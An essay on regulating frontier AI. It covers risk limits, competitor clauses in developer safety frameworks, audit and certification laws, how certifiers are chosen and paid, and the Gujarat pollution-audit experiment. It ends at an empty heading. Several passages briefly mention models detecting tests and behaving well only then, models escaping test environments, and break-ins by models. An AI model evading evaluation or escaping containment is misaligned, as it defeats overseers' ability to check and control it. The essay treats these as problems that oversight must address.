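Human extinction has no agreed price. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be priced at $80 quadrillion. That would justify spending $80 million a year to remove a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction, or $80 billion a year to remove a one-in-a-million chance, and no one can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these two probabilities apart. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and philosophers disagree about how much they should count. If the price were infinite, any chance of extinction would justify any expense, and no developer could release anything.

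A fixed limit on the chance of extinction avoids the need to put a price on extinction. Somebody still has to decide what chance is acceptable, but people can at least debate that directly. One company clearly shouldn't make that decision alone, because almost everybody who bears the risk has no say in what the company does.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks allow a developer to do less if its competitors do less, because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose 80 percent of the attackers whom safeguard A stops could get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. A then prevents $2 million of harm instead of $10 million, which is less than its $5 million cost. The rival can make the same calculation, so both developers may drop a safeguard that would work well if they both used it. A cost-benefit test has this loophole even without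 an explicit clause, while a fixed limit on the risk from a developer's own model has it only if someone adds one.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

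The conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It is also easy to stay more protective than a rival that has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk matters most, and it depends on the kind of estimate that developers find hardest to make. Even without the clause, the framework has OpenAI's advisory group consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

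The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such clause in its sections on accepting risk and choosing safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so that document may soon change.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Version 3.4 was still in force in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

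Under this version, Anthropic makes two promises to delay a model that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which seems the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case.

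Under Anthropic's policy, if the company decides that the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of those competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

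Supporters of the change think the older promises were less firm than they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, says honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both points are fair, but they are also good reasons not to rely on a voluntary policy to determine which safeguards are proportionate.

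The EU Code has a narrower provision, which exempts developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one that anybody can already download. Stealing such a model would gain a thief little, so the exemption makes some sense. But it also means that one developer can remove security duties from many others by publishing a powerful model.

### Limits set by a regulator

If a regulator sets the limit, a developer can't relax it to match a rival, and the rival has to meet it too. Anthropic's policy concludes that having third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. A national limit wouldn't bind a foreign developer whose model people can download, so the argument about competitors would still partly apply.

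The regulator would still depend on somebody's estimate of the risk, but it could reduce that dependence by tying minimum safeguards to test results. For example, any model that helps novices complete a set laboratory task would need filters of a stated strength, regardless of how many would-be terrorists the developer thought there were. This is close to a direct standard, and it requires the regulator to know which tests and filters work.

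Where the regulator doesn't know enough for that, it could fix the disproportion factor and require developers to report the probability at which each rejected safeguard would have become compulsory. For safeguard B with a factor of 3, that probability is 0.125 percent. A reviewer would then only need to judge whether the true probability could plausibly be higher, which is much easier than estimating it. In a similar spirit, Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document their decisions about risk trade-offs and the reasons for them.

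The British approach to safety regulation seems the best model. A regulator would set an upper limit on risk, and developers could not use cost or competition to justify exceeding it. Even below that limit, they would have to keep adding safeguards until they could show that the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

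## How certification works and what a certificate attests

Limits on risk and duties to add safeguards achieve little unless an outsider checks the developer's work. A certificate records the result of that check. Its value depends on what the certifier examined, since one may read a few documents while another spends months testing a model. As of December 2026, neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act provides for a certificate that a frontier model is safe. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028 and California will register auditors from 2029, but a developer with a dangerous model could still pass an audit under either law.

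### Four things a certificate can attest

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a biology test before each release and to withhold any model that scores above 60 percent. A certifier could examine that promise in four ways.

In a document check, the certifier confirms that the framework exists and covers every topic the law lists. In a compliance check, it compares the test logs with the release dates and finds out what happened to the model that scored 63 percent. In an adequacy judgement, it evaluates the promise itself, deciding whether the test is hard enough and whether 60 percent is a sensible limit. In a safety finding, it decides whether one model's risk is acceptably low with the safeguards that its users will actually face.

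| What the certificate attests | Evidence needed | Access needed | What a court or the public may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The required documents exist | The documents and the legal requirements | Unredacted copies | The developer did the paperwork |
| The developer followed its own framework | Test logs, release decisions, incident records | Internal records and staff | The developer kept its promises, which may have been weak |
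| The framework is adequate | Risk estimates, reasons for thresholds, tests of safeguards, an outside standard | Internal records and confidential research | A developer that follows the framework takes reasonable care over the risks it covers |
| A particular model is acceptably safe | Tests of the model and its safeguards, data on how people use it, a limit on risk | The model itself, including a version that doesn't refuse requests | This version posed an acceptable risk on that date, in the uses tested |

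A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. METR thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but found that the company's evidence couldn't establish it. The reverse can also happen if a company carefully follows a framework that requires very little.

Invented numbers show how much it matters whether certification rests on a document check or on thorough tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unacceptably dangerous. A document check stops 10 of the dangerous models and 45 of the 900 safe ones. It stops a higher share of the dangerous models because careless companies are slightly more likely to have poor paperwork. Of the 945 certified models, 90 are dangerous, or 9.5 percent, barely below the 10 percent among all models. If thorough tests stop 80 of the dangerous models and the same 45 safe ones, only 20 of the 875 certified models are dangerous, or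 2.3 percent. A juror who hears only that a model "was certified" can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can learn more from a failed compliance check than from a passed one. A company has probably been careless if it broke its own safety promise, but it could pass the check by promising little. A legislature that wants a certificate to create a presumption of reasonable care should therefore require at least an adequacy judgement.

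The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a type of third-party assessment that it calls supplementation, in which outsiders mainly add expertise or capacity to the developer's own testing rather than evaluate its safety claims. When a company says that outside experts tested its model, it may therefore mean only that it hired extra testers.

### Illinois's annual audits

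Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to compulsory certification of frontier developers. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement the law's most significant departure from California's and New York's.

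Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. That section also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks both the documents and the developer's conduct. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, so the developer in the earlier example could still pass if it had set its limit at 95 percent.

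Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but the Act's wording is narrower. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it. This omission is strange, because an auditor with access to internal records could find unreported incidents.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law doesn't expressly allow the auditor to test the models. An auditor could argue that testing is sometimes necessary, for instance to check whether a filter described in the framework exists, but a developer might well refuse.

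The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the state may never see the most important findings. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

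The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit", but does not vouch for the model. The law requires the developer to have an audit but doesn't require it to pass, so a company with a damning report could go on releasing models. But it would have given the Attorney General a list of its violations, and the law provides for civil penalties. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, but they could try to use the published findings in an ordinary negligence case.

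The ban on misleading statements should also limit what developers claim about their audits. A company that passed a compliance check would risk breaking the law if it then advertised its models as "independently certified safe".

### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Ramos reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 813, the law on voluntary audits. AB 1405 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to set up a public register. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

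A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft covered only audits required by state statute, which would have left out frontier developers because California doesn't require them to be audited. The final definition appears to include a voluntary audit of whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53. A laboratory that only measures whether a model can help make a pathogen might not need to register.

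To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits a description of its services, its qualifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's competence, and the agency must display a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state.

The law's most useful feature is what it requires the audit report to contain. The auditor must describe the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and state whether the company has followed its internal safety standards. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the access it received. A reader could then tell whether an auditor found no problems or lacked the access to look for them. But under AB 1405 the report goes only to the company, and nobody has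 to publish it or give it to the state.

### The two versions of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill provides for independent audits, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also replace differing state rules with a uniform national standard.

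One of the sponsors said the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, unlike the state laws, which use revenue. The June draft would have had IVOs judge whether frameworks were adequate, a deeper check than Illinois's. In their summary of the July bill, the sponsors promise independent audits but don't specify whether the audits would also judge adequacy.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. It relies on IVOs to do the checking and leaves stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

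Without a federal standard, an IVO would have to measure a model against the developer's framework or its own criteria, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The regulator could still block a model that both had approved, but with no published limit to cite, it would have to explain what made that model too dangerous.

Supporters of IVOs see this flexibility as an advantage. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, praised the July bill in a statement on Capitol Releases, arguing that trying to write perfect, permanent rules won't work. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That might work for ordinary accidents, but a verifier of catastrophic risk could do poor work for years before any outcome exposed it.

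### The White House deadline

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed that each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. There is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

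The companies have until the end of January 2027 to write their standards for internal controls and to set up independent committees to check whether they are keeping to the accord. They will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. None of the four deadlines is for finishing an audit, publishing its results or sending them to the government, so on January 1 the public will be able to find out whether each company has an auditor but won't have learned anything about the models.

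### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than any of the American bodies, but it does not certify general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require mitigations if the evaluation raises serious concerns. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

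Under the AI Act, private bodies approved by national authorities issue certificates for certain high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices. This procedure doesn't apply to general-purpose models. A developer that has submitted its Model Report and released the model can't tell a court that the AI Office found the model safe, because the office may not have read the report yet.

| Rule | What the checker examines | Who receives the result | Status |
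|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required documents and compliance with the developer's framework | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The developer | Law, with registration from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk, through audits and continuing assessments | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Bill |
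| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models, through evaluations that rely on IVOs | Presumably the new regulator | Bill |
| EU AI Act | Compliance and systemic risk, including tests of the model | The AI Office | Law, but without a certificate |
| White House accord | Model safety, in areas still to be defined | Not specified in the deadlines | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

### From application to findings

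No law yet lays out a complete procedure for certifying a frontier model, but existing rules suggest how most of the steps could work.

In its application, the developer would identify the model, its safeguards, its intended uses, the risks to examine and the standard to apply. The developer has an incentive to keep this scope narrow. It might ask for a certificate for a chatbot and leave out the version that can run code and browse the web, although the two share the same weights. The certifier should be able to widen the scope, or at least state prominently what the developer left out.

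A certifier may be able to confirm that a test took place by spending a few days reading on the developer's premises, but it would need the raw data to check whether the developer interpreted the results correctly. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a set of transcripts, and an auditor who saw only the company's summary would have missed them too.

To certify a safety finding, the certifier also has to test the model. It can watch the developer's tests, repeat a sample of them or design its own. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing with a different method can show whether the developer's conclusion still holds. The certifier should keep some tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass them.

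Testing for rare failures takes a great many runs. If a model fails in a fraction p of tasks, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A certifier that sees no failures in n test runs can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 runs, that limit is about 1 percent. To support a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, the certifier needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run is a long task that costs $20 in computing, the test costs $600,000 for one type of failure in one version of the model. The result is still weak evidence about real use if the tasks are unrealistic or the model detects that it is being tested.

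The certifier then has to report what it found. A simple pass or fail would hide the difference between a model that easily met the standard and one that barely met it after the certifier had to skip half the tests. The list of limitations that AB 1405 requires would help show that difference. A certificate could also carry conditions. For example, it might be valid only while the biology filters are on, or only if the developer restricts the unfiltered version to approved researchers. A developer that broke a condition would lose the benefit of the certificate.

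### Duration, suspension and appeal

The EU's certificates for high-risk systems can last four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is much too long for frontier AI. Illinois's yearly audits are better, and the Great American AI Act would have required two a year, but models released even six months apart can be very different.

The certifier should be able to suspend a certificate quickly after a serious incident. The developer will object, especially if the certificate protects it from large claims. One solution would be to suspend the protection immediately for any later harm, and hold a hearing on whether the certificate was valid when earlier harm occurred. The law would also have to specify whether protection depends on the certificate's status on the day the developer released the model or on the day of the injury. Otherwise the developer could keep the protection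 it had at release even if the model injures people after a suspension.

AB 1405 gives auditors, but not developers, a basic appeal procedure. Before the state removes an auditor from the register, it must explain why in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The EU requires an appeal procedure for decisions about its certificates. Such procedures mostly help companies that have lost a certificate or failed to get one. Someone who thinks a certifier approved a dangerous model may have no way to challenge the decision. AB 1405 addresses this only slightly, by letting any individual report misconduct by a registered auditor.

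### Frequent updates

Ball noted in the proposal that developers now update their models almost weekly. If the certifier had to repeat the $600,000 test for each update, testing for one type of failure would cost about $31 million a year.

A certificate could instead cover a single version and expire when the developer changes it. This makes it easy to prove what the certificate covers. The certifier can record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. In the pretrial hearing that Scherer proposed, a judge could compare the recorded hash with that of the model that caused the harm. But the hash doesn't cover filters, instructions or connected tools, so the certifier would have to record those separately. Developers would also have a reason to delay security fixes, because each fix would make their certificate expire.

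Certifying the company instead, as Ball proposed, avoids this problem but attests much less about any one model.

One compromise would be to adapt the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which normally require a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A frontier developer and its certifier could similarly agree on a range of permitted updates. The developer would run a fixed set of automated tests on each update and send the certifier any version that scored worse on safety or much better on dangerous capabilities. New tools, or permission to act without human approval, would always require a new review.

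The range should depend on the model's behaviour, not on the amount of additional training, since a little further training can remove a model's refusals. A developer could still change the model's behaviour substantially through many small updates that each passed, so the certifier should compare each new version with the originally certified version as well as the previous one.

### Use before release

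A certificate obtained just before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Public Knowledge, a consumer group quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, wants binding rules for evaluating and managing risks during development, before deployment and after widespread use.

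Illinois requires a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If a model escapes its test environment in the first week of a quarter, the summary might arrive eleven weeks later. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but that requirement doesn't cover every escape.

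Certification could start earlier and in stages. A developer would need a limited certificate, covering monitoring, internet access and the security of its test environments, before running a new model as an agent on its own network. It would need another certificate for public release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would come close to this by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Early certification would slow developers down, and they would probably argue about which experiments needed it, but waiting until release is hard to defend after the incidents of July 2026.

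### Whether regulators can do the work

Almost any agency could carry out a document check. A compliance check needs people who can read test logs and recognise when something is missing. Adequacy judgements and safety findings need some of the same scarce experts that developers are trying to hire.

Certification need not require an enormous staff. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. The EU Code's drafters had five to fifteen developers in mind. If each needed six outside assessors, the total would be 30 to 90, roughly in line with the 100 people the drafting chairs wanted for the AI Office's safety unit. Governments can afford that many people but will struggle to match the developers' salaries.

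The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can run demanding tests on frontier models, but its disagreement with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better shows the limits of such tests. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would write CAISI into law, with a director who would oversee evaluations of AI systems. Both the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on IVOs instead of government testing. The government would then have to employ fewer testers, but it would still need experts who can tell whether an IVO has done its job.

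California has further to go, according to the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others. The state is hiring some people who know the subject, including one of the report's writers, who has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services. In Europe, the think tank interface has urged the AI Office and national governments to support a market for third-party assessment through competitions and grants, and to consider expanding their own testing capacity.

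The certifier doesn't have to train a model, only run it many thousands of times, so computing power is less of an obstacle than it might seem. These runs would usually take place on the developer's computers, since the developer won't want copies of its weights elsewhere. The developer could then see the secret tests unless the two sides agreed on technical protections.

The shortage of reliable methods is harder to fix than the shortage of staff and computing. With more of both, a certifier could run more tests, but it still couldn't determine whether a model was behaving well because it had detected the test. For now, regulators could certify documents and, with proper access, compliance. A few expert bodies can judge whether a framework is adequate. No regulator can yet credibly certify that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe. A safety finding would be credible only if it were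 narrow, for example that a particular version stayed below a stated score on a stated test with its filters on.

### Conditions for a useful assessment, and the industry's objections

The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise and methods. It also describes obstacles that a useful assessment must overcome. The test has to measure what the assessor wants to know, so a certifier assessing weapons risks shouldn't rely on a general biology exam. The assessor also has to anticipate how people will use and misuse the model in different settings. The people involved need some agreement about which risks matter and how they could arise, or each certifier will examine something different.

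Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions yet. It comes closest for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the EU Code and the state laws broadly agree on the risk and testers have some experience. It is furthest for loss of control, because nobody can be sure what a test would have to show.

The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, complained that SB 813 left it unclear which audit standards would count. The new laws partly support this complaint. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and Illinois's law refers to generally accepted auditing standards without naming any for frontier models. If a company buys an audit for its lawyers and the auditor picks the standard, the audit could easily be useless to everybody else.

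Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and security details. Illinois's rules on copying and redaction are meant to address this concern, but they may give companies too much protection. A better compromise would let the developer control where the auditor reads the material, but give a few cleared officials the full report.

Other groups want the state to go much further. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by government. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. Government standards would also answer the Business Software Alliance's question about which standards count, though its members would probably not welcome them.

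The industry's argument that standards are immature is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking compliance, because an auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

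## Who chooses and pays the certifier

If a developer chose its auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor may lose a client by reporting a broken promise it finds in the developer's test logs. Illinois's law and the White House accord both have developers hire their own auditors. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI has proposed the same, while Anthropic's framework and the Great American AI Act would use government-licensed evaluators. Licensing helps, but the developer may still be able to choose and pay the licensed evaluator it prefers.

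### Three ways to appoint a certifier

| | Public agency | Private body that the developer chooses | Private body that the regulator assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | The developer | All developers, through a levy that the regulator pays out |
| Who can remove the certifier | Legislators can cut its budget, and the government can replace its head | The developer can hire a rival, and the regulator can withdraw the licence | The regulator |
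| What happens to a strict certifier | The developer appeals, or lobbies politicians | It loses the client and perhaps others | It keeps its income, unless the regulator objects |

A developer can't dismiss a public agency, but it can complain to the politicians who control the agency's budget. The agency's staff may also hope to work for the developer later, or share its assumptions because they used to work there. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. An agency that is short of experts may let the company do the checking itself, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing.

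When the developer chooses a private certifier, the certifier's financial incentive to approve a model depends on how many clients it has. Suppose it has four, each paying $5 million a year. If it refuses a certificate and that client leaves, it loses a quarter of its revenue. If it approves a dangerous model, it could lose its licence and all its revenue, but only if the regulator finds out. Approving dangerous models is therefore more profitable on average unless the regulator catches more than one in four wrongful approvals. With 15 such clients, that threshold falls to one in 15. Frontier AI has few developers, so each client would provide a large share of a certifier's revenue.

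If the regulator assigns the certifier and pays it from a levy, the certifier doesn't lose a client by writing a strict report. It has to please the regulator rather than the developer. That is an improvement if the regulator wants accurate reports, but a government eager for quick releases could favour lenient certifiers. Assigning certifiers at random makes this harder.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

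Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets give the choice to the developer but try to stop it from choosing leniency. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who now works at Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and have since developed it further. Their scheme has four parts:

1. Government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
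2. Government licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes, and loses its licence if they stop doing so.
3. Every company that the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.

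The third part separates this scheme from Ball's, which developers may decline to join.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) present the scheme as a remedy for two deficits. Governments have a technical deficit because they can't turn broad goals into precise requirements as fast as AI changes. They usually fill the gap with standards from private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This creates a democratic deficit, because a standard on bias in AI involves political choices, unlike one on the width of a screw thread. The public also can't easily read these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards, and the licence forbade them to share the documents.

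Under regulatory markets, elected governments would make the political choices and private regulators would work out the methods. A private regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the cars' data and train its own model to spot behaviour that leads to accidents. For language models, Hadfield and Clark propose moving some adversarial testing from the developers to independent companies.

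### Competition on cost or on leniency

The best argument for competition is that companies could make money by inventing better tests. Certifiers still can't tell whether a model is behaving well because it has detected the test, and a company that solved this problem could sell its solution to every developer. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would build such tools. Competition also protects developers from a certifier that is slow, expensive or wrong, and a certifier licensed in several countries could save them from repeating the same tests.

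Developers would also like a certifier that finds fewer problems. Hadfield and Clark respond that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on quality, because government would set the quality when it granted the licence. This could work for bank fraud, where an agency can count the fraudulent transactions, but it works much less well for catastrophes.

Suppose a careful certifier keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients at 1 percent, and a lax one lets it rise to 2 percent. The careful certifier has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the lax one 82 percent. If neither has one in that time, the government would barely be able to tell which certifier was careful. Meanwhile, the lax certifier could have charged less and won most of the clients.

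Credit ratings show how a client's money affects a private assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies that issued the debt paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

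### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also tested whether changing who chooses and pays an auditor makes its reports more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

The audit scheme had strict formal rules. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

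The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to have these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
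- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent measurements.

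| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| The same share when the engineers measured | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Share of readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

("Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.)

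The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. But some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors were not the explanation. This is a reason to doubt that the good intentions of AI safety experts would make up for bad incentives.

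Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

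The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would let auditors pocket the difference, and re-checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

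### What would carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has the same basic conflict of interest as pollution control, and the remedy is also to stop the company from choosing and paying the certifier. The two fields differ in several ways that affect the details.

Gujarat's regulator had plenty of auditors to choose from, as 42 firms took part in the first year. Few organisations work on checking frontier AI, and they are small. One nonprofit that promotes independent audits, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune (2026). Its donors included Fathom, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers. Tech Policy Press points out that small assessors can easily become dependent on the AI companies they evaluate.

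With only three certifiers and six developers, the result of a random draw would be fairly predictable. But a developer still couldn't dismiss its certifier, and that protection doesn't depend on the number of certifiers. A bigger problem is that the regulator may also be unable to dismiss a bad certifier if the other two have no staff to spare. The government would need some testers of its own to take over the work.

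Understanding a frontier developer also takes much longer than taking samples at a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A three-year term might be a reasonable compromise for AI, because a certifier that stays much longer may grow too friendly with the developer.

They add that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history shows this incentive isn't enough without oversight. A developer choosing among a few famous certifiers could still prefer the most lenient one.

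Re-checks are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, two competent people who sampled the same chimney should have got similar readings, and the law set a limit to compare them with. An AI certifier's compliance check is fairly similar. A second team could verify a random fifth of the test results the certifier accepted. If the certifier had accepted ten false results, the second team would have an 89 percent chance of checking at least one of them. But if the certifier must judge whether a safety framework is adequate, two honest experts may disagree, and the regulator can't pay a bonus for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

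A regulator could also plant errors to test a certifier's diligence without waiting for a disaster. With the developer's cooperation, it might remove a failed test from the logs and see whether the certifier notices. Rahman (2012), a theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, proposes a similar way to keep monitors honest.

Ordinary professional rules would help too. Partnership on AI recommends public registers of AI assessors, regular checks of their competence, and bodies that investigate complaints and publish the outcomes. But Gujarat already had certificates and penalties before the experiment, and its auditors still lied. Such rules can therefore supplement independent payment but not replace it.

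### How to reward a vigilant certifier

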